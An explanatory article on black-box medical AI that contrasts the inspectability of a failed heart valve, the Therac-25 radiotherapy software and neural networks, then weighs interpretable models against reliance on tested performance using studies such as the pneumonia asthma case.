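# Black-box medical AI: why being able to inspect a system matters for judging its safety

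## How a learned medical system differs from a mechanical device

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) is software that helps with clinical tasks such as finding disease on a scan, predicting a patient's risk or planning an operation. Programmers wrote the rules of older medical software by hand. Most medical AI today comes from machine learning, in which a computer adjusts a mathematical model until its outputs fit a large set of examples, such as X-rays that radiologists have labelled. By August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, had authorised 950 devices with AI or machine-learning functions (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*).

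Many learned medical systems are black boxes. Anyone can observe their inputs and outputs, but the people who need to understand the reasons for an output cannot. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) point out in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* that with deep neural networks, a very common type, even the designers cannot follow the reasoning behind each output. Some researchers would allow only models that people can understand. Others would rely on tested performance, or would keep the opaque model and explain its outputs afterwards.

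Much of the disagreement is about inspectability, which is how well a person with access to a system can find out how it works and why it produced a given output. After an accident with an ordinary device, engineers expect to open it and look for the cause. How well this works depends on the kind of device, as a heart valve, a radiotherapy machine and a neural network illustrate.

### A heart valve

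Surgeons implanted the Björk-Shiley convexo-concave heart valve from the late 1970s until 1986, when it left the market. In this simple device, a disc tilts open and shut inside a metal ring with each heartbeat, and metal struts keep the disc from escaping. An engineer can state the function of each part in a sentence, and each can wear out in ways that engineers know from other machines. *Acoustic diagnosis of the onset of strut fracture* (Eberhardt and Chassaing, 1993) reports that an artificial valve closes some 40 million times a year. Repeated loading can cause fatigue, in which small cracks form in the metal and grow until the part breaks. *Prediction of Failure in Existing Heart Valve Designs* (2007) sets the target for an artificial valve at more than a billion cycles over 40 years and treats fatigue as one of the main threats to its durability.

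Engineers can list a mechanical device's possible failures before anything goes wrong because they already know its parts and how those parts fail. The standard method is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which the analyst lists how each component could fail, how likely that is, and what the consequence would be. A failure mode, in the general sense, is a tendency to go wrong repeatedly under particular conditions. For the Björk-Shiley valve, one row of an FMEA table might give the outlet strut as the part, a fatigue fracture of its legs as the failure, and the escape of the disc, which is usually fatal, as the consequence.

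Blot, Ibrahim and colleagues (2005) counted 633 reports of this failure, a fracture of the outlet strut, among 86,000 implanted valves by December 2003. The best account of what examining the part can reveal is a *Lancet* article by the Dutch heart surgeon Bas de Mol and colleagues. It is included in *Need for Renotification to Patients With the Bjork-Shiley Convexo-Concave Valve* (1994), a letter to the FDA from the American consumer group Public Citizen. De Mol's team obtained 24 valves that Dutch surgeons had removed from 22 patients between November 1991 and January 1993. The surgeons removed them because statistics put these patients at higher risk, and in some cases also because of other heart complaints. Nobody had any sign that a particular valve was defective.

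Seven of the 24 valves had one leg of the outlet strut broken right through, leaving only the other leg to hold the disc. These breaks were invisible to the naked eye but visible under a microscope at 25 times magnification. Two more valves showed what looked like early fatigue damage. The team then asked the manufacturer for its production records, which listed who had welded the strut on 20 of the valves. Employee 2295 had welded ten of them, and six of those ten had a broken leg, compared with one of the ten welded by others.

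Inspection worked well here. It found a defect in patients who had no symptoms of it, and it pointed to a step in the factory that someone could check. But the sample was small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of broken struts was wide, from 13% to 52%, and the welding explanation was not conclusive.

*Welding metallurgy's putative influence on Bjork-Shiley convexo-concave valve outlet strut failures* (Wenzel, 1999) reported on 60 valves, some fractured and some intact, with each joint cut into sections. All the fractured valves had the fine parallel marks that fatigue leaves in metal, and the direction of the marks showed that every crack had begun on the inflow side of the strut, which is the side under tension. Of the fractures, 17% had started outside the weld. Weld flaws were at least as common in intact valves as in fractured ones. With one exception, no weld feature seemed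 to have contributed to a fracture.

Examiners of failed Björk-Shiley heart valves could say which part broke, where the crack began and how it spread, but they continued to disagree about why. An early post-mortem report, *Strut Fracture in the New Bjørk Shiley Mitral Valve Prosthesis* (1981), blamed brittle metal. *The design and development of a stented tissue mitral and aortic heart valve replacement for human implantation* instead attributes the failures to the disc striking the outlet strut as the valve closed, which bent the metal beyond its elastic limit. If that is right, the fault lay in the design, and even a perfectly made strut could break.

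### A radiotherapy machine

Conventional software fails because somebody wrote an instruction that does the wrong thing in some circumstance, not because a part wears out. The instruction stays in the code, where anyone with access can find it. The best-known medical case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled machine for treating cancer with radiation, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the events from lawsuits and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

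The machine could treat patients with electrons or with X-rays. Making X-rays required a beam about 100 times stronger, which struck a metal target and passed through a filter before it reached the patient. A turntable moved the equipment for each mode into place. If the strong beam came on with the turntable in the wrong position, it hit the patient at nearly full strength. Earlier machines had mechanical and electrical safeguards against this, but AECL relied mostly on software for this one.

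On March 21, 1986, an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, went back to correct it, and started the treatment. The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and its display showed that the patient had received too little radiation. She pressed the key to proceed. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, an older unit of radiation dose. Later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, and the patient died five months after the accident. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the malfunction, and suggested an electrical fault. The clinic had this checked, found no fault, and resumed treatments. Four days later the same thing happened to a second patient, who died within three weeks.

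This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, sat down with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. After many attempts they got the message to appear. Leveson and Turner recount that the overdose occurred only if the operator made the correction quickly, as an experienced typist would. AECL's engineers failed to reproduce the fault until Hager told them this.

The cause was then found in the code. Once the operator reached the bottom of the screen, the program began setting the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds, and it checked for corrections only early in that interval. If the operator began and finished a correction within those eight seconds, the turntable still moved, because a separate routine controlled it, but the beam kept its X-ray settings.

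A different error caused the sixth overdose, in Yakima, Washington, in January 1987. Before treatment, the program ran a set-up routine several hundred times, adding one to a counter on each run. It checked the turntable only if the counter was not zero. But the counter was stored in a single byte, which can hold values only up to 255, so on every 256th run it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator happened to press the "set" button at that moment. The repair was simply to give the counter a fixed value instead of adding to it.

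In both cases an investigator could name the faulty variable, trace its effect step by step to the beam, and propose a change. No examination of a heart valve gives such a definite answer. But it took ten months and five overdoses to reach that point, even though the code was readable all along. AECL had blamed the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, on a faulty switch, though it could never make the switch fail in tests. After replacing the switch arrangement, it claimed that safety had improved by at least five orders of magnitude. Three of the six overdoses, including Hamilton's, have never been tied to a particular error in the code. Leveson writes in *Medical Devices* that no authority opened an official investigation.

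Readable code also did not let anyone rule out further faults in the machine. An FDA official wrote in February 1987 that the agency could not possibly find every failure mode of the software. An outside consultant later inspected the most dangerous functions line by line. The consultant found no way for beam scanning or energy selection to produce a wrong result, but the code was so complex and the time so short that the inspection could not give much confidence in those two functions. AECL therefore added safeguards that worked without the computer.

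FMEA had the same difficulty. Software has no list of components with known rates of wear, so AECL's analysts treated any combination of software faults as one event and did not ask how it might come about. Leveson and Turner considered this reasonable and cautious, but they objected that AECL then gave every kind of software failure the same probability, as if everything that can go wrong with a car were equally likely. Auditors have since tried to adapt FMEA to AI, where the components are even harder to list.

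The Therac-25 was an extreme case. *Software Quality Lessons from Medical Device Failure Data* (Wallace and Kuhn, 1999), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, surveys more ordinary software faults. It covers FDA records of 383 medical devices that manufacturers recalled over software between 1983 and 1997. None of these failures killed or seriously injured anyone. The records were detailed enough to classify the fault in 342 cases. Of these, 43% were errors of logic and 24% were errors of calculation. The rest fell into eleven smaller groups, such as changes that broke something elsewhere in the program.

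Wallace and Kuhn could classify the faults because each one departed from what someone had intended, such as a constant with the wrong value or a limit that nobody had checked. They could also ask what test would have exposed each fault. The records were detailed enough to answer this for 109 of the failures, and all but three of those required at most two conditions to occur together. One ventilator, for example, could fail when its altitude setting was zero and the flow was below 2.2 litres a minute. This makes thorough testing more practical, because although a device with 20 inputs of ten settings each has 10<sup>20</sup> possible combinations, 180 well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings.

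The other 233 records did not contain enough detail, and many listed the cause only as "software error". So even for software that people can read, most of the public evidence about what went wrong was too vague to learn much from.

### A neural network

A neural network is also software, but the part that produces its output contains no written rules. That part consists of layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, usually replaces a negative sum with zero, and passes the result to the next layer. Programmers decide the number of units and how they connect, and training sets the weights.

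An invented example with two inputs and two units in the middle, or "hidden", layer is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose it estimates the probability that a patient has a bacterial infection from temperature, T, and white-cell count, W, both scaled so that 0 is normal and 1 is clearly raised. Suppose training has produced these weights:

- Hidden unit A = 2T − W, or 0 if that is negative
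- Hidden unit B = 2W − T, or 0 if that is negative
- Score S = A + 1.5B − 1.5
- Output = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−S</sup>), which turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1

For a patient with a clearly raised temperature and a half-raised white-cell count, T is 1 and W is 0.5. Unit A gives 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Unit B gives 1 − 1 = 0. The score is 1.5 + 0 − 1.5 = 0, and the output is 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%. The same arithmetic gives the results for five other patients:

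| Temperature (T) | White cells (W) | Unit A | Unit B | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 18% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 82% |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 73% |

Every part of this system is visible, but a doctor cannot tell from any one weight whether a higher white-cell count counts for or against infection. The white-cell count (W) has a weight of −1 in unit A and +2 in unit B. In patients with a normal temperature, the output rises steadily with the count. In patients with a fever, it falls from 62% to 50% and then climbs to 73% as the count rises. The dip might reflect something real about infections or an accident of the patients in the training set, and the weights would be the same either way. Unit A has no name, and nobody designed it to measure anything.

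With two hidden units, a reader can still work out everything the network will ever do by considering the four possible patterns of which units are at zero and which are not. Ten units allow up to 1,024 patterns and a hundred allow more than 10<sup>30</sup>, although not all of them can occur in practice. Diagnostic models often contain millions of weights, as Hatherley and colleagues note. Reading out five million weights at one a second would take 58 days without a break, and the result would be a list of numbers like the ones above. The number of inputs grows too. A modest greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels supplies 50,176 of them, and no pixel has a meaning of its own as a ventilator's altitude setting does.

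Size is only part of the difficulty. The Therac-25's program was also too long for anyone to hold in mind, but people still found the faulty counter because programmers had divided the code into named routines with specific jobs. A strut or a counter can be defective because it has a specification to depart from, whereas a network's individual weights have no specifications. When a network misreads a scan, every multiplication may have been correct, and there may be no broken part to find. Researchers are trying to find out whether trained networks nonetheless contain something like working parts that nobody deliberately put there.

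### What access to the files would cure

People call a system opaque for several reasons, some of which are easy to remedy. Hatherley and colleagues list deliberate concealment, lack of technical knowledge, and the size or complexity of the model.

Manufacturers have also concealed information about devices that don't use machine learning. AECL refused to show the Therac-25's code to the hospitals that used it. In 1980, Viking Björk, a surgeon who had helped design the heart valve, threatened to publish cases of broken struts. A Shiley executive asked him by telex not to, on the grounds that "we expect a few more". *1994: Bjork-Shiley Heart Valve Defect*, a textbook case study, describes the exchange and reports that Björk held off publishing until 1985. A law or court order can end this kind of secrecy, for example by requiring a manufacturer of medical AI to hand over its model files.

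When lack of technical knowledge is all that prevents people from inspecting a system, access to the code and an expert to read it are enough. Few doctors could have read the Therac-25's code, which was in assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions. But a hospital with the code could have hired somebody who could.

Neither access nor expertise is enough when a system is opaque because of its complexity. An engineer with the complete file of weights and years of experience is still like the reader with the table, except that the table has millions of entries. This kind of opacity separates a large neural network from the valve and the radiotherapy machine, and it is the central issue in the argument over black boxes in medicine.

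The philosopher Anders Søgaard, quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. Training opacity means that experts cannot tell by inspection how the training data produced the weights. Inference opacity means that they cannot tell by inspection why the model gives a particular output for a particular input.

The small network can illustrate training opacity. Suppose the patient with a fever and a half-raised white-cell count, for whom the output was 50%, did have an infection. The output was then 0.5 below the right answer of 1, and a common training method moves each weight a little in the direction that would have reduced this error. With a typical small step, the weight of unit A in the score goes from 1 to 1.075 and the weight of temperature in unit A from 2 to 2.05. Unit B's output was zero for this patient, so its weights don't change. The network's output for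 the same patient is now about 56%. Training repeats this step many times for every example, so each patient affects weights that all the others have changed too.

The result also depends on details with no medical meaning. Hatherley and colleagues point out that learning algorithms are highly sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the examples. Somebody with the training data, the training program and a record of the order and the starting weights could in principle repeat the training and get the same network. This would be valuable to an auditor, who could remove a group of patients, train again and see what changed. It would show that these data lead to these weights, but not how. Inference opacity remains even with access to the files, because people can see every calculation but cannot interpret them.

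### Where the contrast is weaker

Mechanical devices are easier to inspect in principle than in practice. A valve inside a living patient is out of reach, so Eberhardt and Chassaing listened to the clicks of implanted valves, hoping to hear a strut that was about to break. De Mol's team could look at the valves it studied only because 22 people had undergone heart surgery. When a patient died suddenly at home, the death looked like any other heart attack, and post-mortems were rare, so De Mol and his colleagues suspected that many fractures had gone unreported.

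Physical evidence also gets lost. After the first Yakima overdose, in December 1985, the patient had striped burns that might have matched the slots in a tray the machine used, but the hospital had thrown the trays away before anyone realised the burns were abnormal. Staff X-rayed the patient's heating pad to see if its wires fitted the pattern. They did not, and the hospital recorded the cause as unknown.

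A neural network is in one respect easier to investigate than a mechanical part, because its failure can usually be repeated. A strut breaks only once, and examining it under a microscope means cutting it up. A trained network is a file, so if the hospital has kept the version it used and the patient's image or measurements, an investigator can rerun the case and get the same output, apart from tiny rounding differences between computers. This does not apply to systems that add chance on purpose, as many text generators do. Repeating the Therac-25's error was harder, and Hager had to practise typing fast before he could do it. An investigator of a neural network can also change one thing at a time. The table above holds the temperature fixed and varies the white-cell count, which reveals the odd dip.

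Such experiments show only how the output responds to the changes someone thought to try. They also depend on records. If a company updates its model every few months and keeps no old versions, investigators can't run these experiments on the versions it replaced.

### Measuring performance instead

Because developers can learn so little from a medical network's weights, they usually argue that it is safe by counting how often it is right. A few measures recur throughout the literature.

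A network like the one above outputs a score, and somebody must decide how high that score has to be before a doctor gets an alert. This threshold is called the operating point. The patient in the table with a fever and a normal white-cell count scores 62%, which counts as positive if the operating point is 60% but negative if it is 65%, even though the model is the same.

The operating point determines two figures. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. In a group of 1,000 patients, 100 of them ill, a system that flags 80 of the ill patients has a sensitivity of 80%. If it clears 810 of the 900 healthy people, its specificity is 90%. It then raises 90 false alarms and 80 correct ones, so more than half of the people it flags are healthy. A lower threshold might raise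 the sensitivity to 95% and reduce the specificity to 70%. The system would then miss five sick patients rather than 20, but it would raise 270 false alarms. Which is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and what happens to the people who get a false alarm.

To compare models without choosing a threshold, researchers use the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen one without it. Suppose three sick patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are nine ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one, and the sick patient has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. Random scoring gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. But a hospital treats patients using a particular threshold, and two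 models with the same AUC can perform quite differently at that threshold.

All these figures describe performance on the patients who were tested. The strictest common check is external validation, which means testing the model on patients from a place or period that supplied none of its training data. This matters because a network's performance can worsen even when the network itself hasn't changed. A strut has to crack before it fails, but a model that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients, or in the same hospital some years later. Babic and colleagues include this among the problems that do not fit the "malfunction" category in the FDA's reporting system, which developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants.

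## The case for using only models that people can read

Some researchers think that good test results alone do not make a medical model safe. They want doctors to use interpretable models, which are simple or structured enough for a person to follow how they reach each output. Caruana (2017), a computer scientist at Microsoft Research, told an audience that a hypothetical model trained on a million patients, with an AUC of 0.95, would not be safe to use until a human expert could understand and edit it. His view goes back to a mid-1990s project that people on all sides of the debate still discuss.

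### The pneumonia study

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. On one set of patients, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method that multiplies each measurement by a fixed weight and adds up the results, reached only 0.77. The researchers still chose logistic regression because they thought the networks were too risky to use on real patients.

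Their reason came from another method in the comparison, which produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. This pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. Without it, they would have been in much greater danger than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have denied asthmatic patients the care that had lowered their death rate.

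Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same intensive care, so the rule would have made the predictions more accurate.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to remove it, such as leaving asthma out of the inputs or training without asthmatic patients, but they had no way to find out what else the networks had learned. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women also received prompt treatment, a network might rate them as low-risk and recommend sending them home. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but as a single negative weight that anyone could see and change.

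The researchers inferred from the rule what the networks had learned about asthma. They could have checked by giving a network the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, but they would have known to try this only because they had seen the rule. The case is therefore good evidence for building an interpretable model, but weaker evidence for using only interpretable models, because the model that exposed the danger was not the one the researchers were thinking of using.

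### How an additive model works

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the pneumonia data with a generalised additive model, a more flexible relative of logistic regression. They had records of 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, with 46 facts about each. The basic model has this form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β<sub>0</sub> + f<sub>1</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>) + f<sub>2</sub>(x<sub>2</sub>) + … + f<sub>46</sub>(x<sub>46</sub>)

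Here p is the probability of death, and each x is one fact about the patient, such as age. Each f is a curve that turns that fact into points, and β<sub>0</sub> is a starting score, the same for everyone. The left-hand side is the log odds, a scale on which one extra point multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. In logistic regression every f is a straight line, whereas an additive model can learn curves that bend. The team also allowed ten terms that each combine two facts, such as age and cancer, and people can view these as coloured grids.

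The curve for age is flat at −0.27 points from 18 to 50, then rises, crossing zero at about 70 and reaching +0.35 at 86. With a starting score of −2.2 (a death rate of about 10%), a 40-year-old who is average in every other respect scores −2.47, a risk of 7.8%. An 86-year-old who is otherwise average scores −1.85, a risk of 13.6%. In an additive model without the paired terms, age affects the result only through this curve, so a doctor can see its whole effect on one graph, unlike the effect of the white-cell count in the small neural network.

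A doctor can also question details of the age curve, which jumps slightly at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement and changes in health insurance might explain the first jump, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. The curve falls after 100, but so few patients were that old that the fall probably means nothing. The heart rate curve looked odd because whoever compiled the data had entered normal or unmeasured rates as zero, leaving no recorded rates between 40 and 120.

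Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025), in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, found the asthma effect again when they used additive models on pneumonia records from 1989. Asthma lowered the odds of death by 20%, or about −0.22 points. For the 40-year-old above, that would reduce the predicted risk from 7.8% to 6.4%. A doctor could remove the effect by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it. Setting it to zero would bring the risk back to 7.8%, and changing it to +0.5 would raise the risk to 12%. But the data cannot show which positive number is right, because most of the asthmatic patients had received intensive care, so the doctor has to choose it using other knowledge.

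The graphs showed two similar effects that the researchers in the 1990s had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, probably because patients with these conditions received earlier or more aggressive care. The data did contain other misleading patterns, which supports the earlier decision not to trust the networks.

### From one study to a general rule

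In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) proposes that nobody should use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey, would require anyone who wants to use a black box to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. It predicts that black boxes would rarely meet this requirement.

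Strict proof of this kind may be impossible, because nobody can try every possible model. Rudin also suggests a weaker rule that is easier to enforce, which would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Rudin gives a theoretical reason to expect that good interpretable models often exist. Many different models usually fit a limited set of data almost equally well, and Rudin calls this group the Rashomon set. If the group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple model. The pneumonia data are consistent with this, since five different methods had AUCs between 0.843 and 0.858. But the argument is only a reason to look for a simple model, and finding one may take a lot of computing and expert time.

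A doctor often knows something about a patient that is not among the model's inputs, and can allow for it sensibly only by seeing what the model has already taken into account. Complicated models also leave more room for data entry mistakes. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a tool American courts use to predict reoffending, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff get 1% of the entries wrong, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. Rudin also argues that explanations added to a black box cannot be completely faithful to it.

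In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretable models even when they are less accurate. They point out that patients benefit only if doctors respond well to a system's outputs, and that doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Suppose an opaque system detects 90 of 100 ill patients but doctors act on only 70% of its alerts, so 63 patients get treatment. With an interpretable system that detects 85, 68 would get treatment if doctors acted on 80% of its alerts, but only about 64 if they acted on 75%. These numbers are invented, and whether the interpretable system would help more patients depends on the real figures in a particular clinic.

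Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, focus more on safety. They write that "black boxes fail silently", meaning that a model can go badly wrong in a new group of patients without anyone noticing until it does harm. They imagine a system that gives a patient who looks well a 73% chance of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model may have detected early signs of deterioration, or the patient's list of medicines may resemble those of earlier sepsis patients. The doctor can't tell which, so must either follow the alert blindly or ignore it.

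Interpretable methods can also fail unnoticed if nobody reads them, as one of Mangalam and Kiyono's own examples illustrates. Doctors use the QT interval, a measurement from a heart tracing, to judge the risk of dangerous heart rhythms. The interval shortens as the heart speeds up, so the machine uses a formula to correct for heart rate. For an interval of 350 milliseconds at 100 beats a minute, Bazett's formula gives 452 milliseconds and Fridericia's gives 415. A common upper limit for men is 450, so the choice of formula can decide whether a patient's result counts as abnormal. Any medical student could follow either formula, but doctors often do not know which one their machine uses.

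Mangalam and Kiyono would allow opaque models in some cases. In their example, an opaque model would catch 85% of impending cardiac arrests and an interpretable one would catch 75%. They would accept the opaque model if developers had made a serious effort to build a better interpretable one, had tested the opaque model's behaviour thoroughly, and had shown that the gain was large enough. They think few of the opaque models now in use meet these conditions.

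### Misleading curves and oversized models

A person can understand exactly how a model works and still draw the wrong conclusion about the disease. Lengerich and colleagues found an example in intensive-care records. Creatinine is a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so higher levels should mean a higher risk of death. In their additive model, the risk rose until creatinine reached about 3.5 milligrams per decilitre and then fell. The fall coincided with greater use of continuous dialysis, which suggests that the sickest patients did better because they received more treatment. Someone who thought the curve reflected biology alone might conclude that very high creatinine protects patients. Lengerich and colleagues warn that an automated system could recommend withholding treatment to keep creatinine high.

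Caruana and colleagues give the same warning about their own curves, which describe the model exactly but reflect only correlations. The asthma rule attracted attention because it contradicted what doctors knew. A misleading pattern that agreed with medical opinion would be much easier to miss, even if the model displayed it clearly.

Some interpretable models are also too large for anyone to check in full. Caruana and colleagues built a second additive model, with 4,456 terms, to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. At one minute per term, reading it would take about 74 hours. They instead examined the terms that mattered most for three patients. One patient, with a predicted risk of 93%, had been admitted 19 times in the previous year. Examining a patient's main terms helps a doctor understand that prediction, but a harmful term that affects only a few patients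 could go unnoticed until one of them arrived.

Even a single curve can be hard to interpret. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that additive models with paired terms often learn shapes so irregular that nobody can meaningfully compare them with medical knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts each paired term to a smooth hill or dip. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as standard additive models and nearly as accurate as those with paired terms.

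### Accuracy on tables of measurements

Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. The claim is strongest for tabular data, in which each row is a patient and each column is a meaningful variable, such as age or blood pressure. On the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues' additive model with paired terms reached an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. On the readmission data, the additive model and the best opaque method both reached 0.783.

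Reviews of medical prediction models have often found that logistic regression predicts about as well as more complex methods. *Machine Learning Prediction of Incident Hypertension in Australian Men* reports almost identical results for logistic regression and three more complex methods. It also cites a review of 71 comparisons, which found no advantage for machine learning over logistic regression in studies with a low risk of bias. *Systematic evaluation of predictive models for futile recanalization before thrombectomy*, a review of models for stroke patients, gives a mean AUC of 0.83 for regression and 0.81 for machine learning. The machine-learning results varied much more, from 0.65 to 0.98. In *Accuracy of Machine Learning Models for Early Prediction of Major Cardiovascular Events*, complex models did very well on the patients used to train them, but on other patients they scored 0.76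 and logistic regression scored 0.80 on a measure similar to the AUC.

Small samples partly explain these results, because a flexible model can fit accidents in the data that do not recur in new patients. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*, also found no strict trade-off on tabular data. But opaque methods have improved quickly since then. Many of the newest are neural networks that developers have already trained on large numbers of other tables. A leaderboard in *TabAbax* (2026), published in November, compares 99 methods on 51 sets of data, not only medical ones. It includes the explainable boosting machine, a widely used additive model with paired terms:

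| Method | Type | Rating | Average reduction in error if the best method replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Opaque | 1,957 | 4% |
| XGBoost | Opaque | 1,336 | 18% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Interpretable | 1,220 | 21% |
| Linear model | Interpretable | 949 | 35% |

The last three rows give results after tuning, in which developers adjust a method's settings to suit the data. The ratings work like those in chess. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means a method should win ten times for every loss. By that formula, XGBoost, which adds together many small decision trees, should beat the explainable boosting machine on about two datasets in three, and Kumo-Tabular should beat it on more than 98% of them. The ratings count wins but not their size, so the last column matters too. If an interpretable model has an AUC of 0.80, it is 0.20 short of a perfect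 score, and reducing that gap by 21% would raise the AUC to about 0.84.

Results on medical data alone are more favourable to simple models. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compares logistic regression with TabPFN, a pretrained network, on nine medical classification tasks. Logistic regression had a slightly higher AUC on two tasks and was at most 0.016 behind on six. On the ninth, which concerned kidney disease, its AUC was much lower, at 0.688 against 0.818 for TabPFN.

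Models that rank high on general leaderboards do not always do well on hospital records. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that XGBoost outscored the newer TabPFN-3 on two large collections of intensive-care data, by 0.819 to 0.792 on one and 0.792 to 0.759 on the other.

In medicine, using an interpretable model therefore often sacrifices almost no accuracy but occasionally sacrifices a lot, and a developer has to try both kinds of model to find out. A fair comparison should include more than one interpretable model. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no consistent ranking on classification tasks. It also found that models designed to be especially compact took much longer to train. Rudin's weaker rule, which requires developers to publish the comparison,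 would at least show the difference in accuracy for each device.

### Images

An additive model with one curve for every pixel would be useless, because a pixel has no medical meaning on its own. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition and that interpretability is harder to define for images. One approach is to build a neural network that has to reach its answer through steps people recognise.

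A prototype network does this by comparing parts of a new image with parts of training images. During training, it selects small patches that are typical of each category. It then finds the areas of a new image most similar to those patches, multiplies each similarity by a weight, and adds up the results for each category. Rudin shows a network that identifies a clay-coloured sparrow by comparing its head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in the training images. These comparisons are part of the calculation, not an explanation produced afterwards.

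Rudin reports that such networks have been about as accurate as the ordinary networks they came from, although they are harder to train. But the example involves recognising birds, which is very different from finding a faint tumour. The network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a radiologist might see that it has matched the edge of a lump with the edge of an earlier cancer without knowing whether it responded to the shape or to the brightness of the scan.

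A concept-based model first estimates findings that doctors already use and then combines them. For a knee X-ray, one part of the model might score bone spurs and narrowing of the joint from 0 to 1, and a simple formula might then calculate the severity of arthritis:

Severity = 2 × spurs + 2 × narrowing

If the model gives 0.9 for spurs and 0.5 for narrowing, the severity is 2.8 out of 4. A doctor who sees no spurs can change the 0.9 to 0, which lowers the severity to 1.0 and is much easier than changing millions of weights. But an ordinary neural network still produces the scores for spurs and narrowing, so the doctor can see the scores without knowing why the network gave them. Somebody also has to label those findings in the training images. And if the disease produces a sign that nobody has named, the formula leaves it out, whereas an unrestricted network might learn to use it.

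### Language models

No interpretable equivalent exists for the large language models that answer medical questions or summarise a patient's notes. An additive model needs a fixed list of inputs with stable meanings, but the meaning of a word depends on its context. A model that gave the word "asthma" a fixed number of points would treat "has asthma", "no asthma" and "mother had asthma" alike. Extra terms for pairs of words could deal with "no asthma", but the meaning of a medical note often depends on whole sentences or on something written pages earlier. Language models also produce text, which an additive model small enough to read can't do.

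For tasks such as drafting discharge letters, there is no interpretable model to compare with a language model. Rudin's original rule would not forbid a hospital to use a language model for these tasks, because it applies only where an equally good interpretable model exists. The rule could still apply if the hospital used the same language model to predict a patient's risk of death, since additive models can do that from ordinary measurements.

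A hospital could also use a language model to extract facts, such as a history of asthma, from doctors' notes and an additive model to calculate the risk from those facts. The readmission model already used summaries of doctors' notes among its inputs. The extraction would remain opaque, but a doctor could check each fact against the original note before relying on the result.

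## The case for relying on tested performance

A hospital cannot choose a readable language model, but some philosophers and doctors would not insist on a readable model even where one exists. They think a medical tool should be accepted if it does well in careful tests, whether or not anyone can say how it works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 papers, published over six years, on whether clinical AI must be explainable, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one. Two authors stood out as figureheads. Floridi wants to add explainability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, while the philosopher Alex John London puts accuracy first and argues that medicine has long done the same.

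### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

London argues that medical knowledge is much patchier than engineering knowledge. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because engineers understand the forces and materials involved, and it seems natural to expect the same of a doctor or a machine that advises one. But doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Other defenders of opaque AI, whom Blackman and Veerapen quote, add paracetamol, the diabetes drug metformin and gastric bypass surgery to the list.

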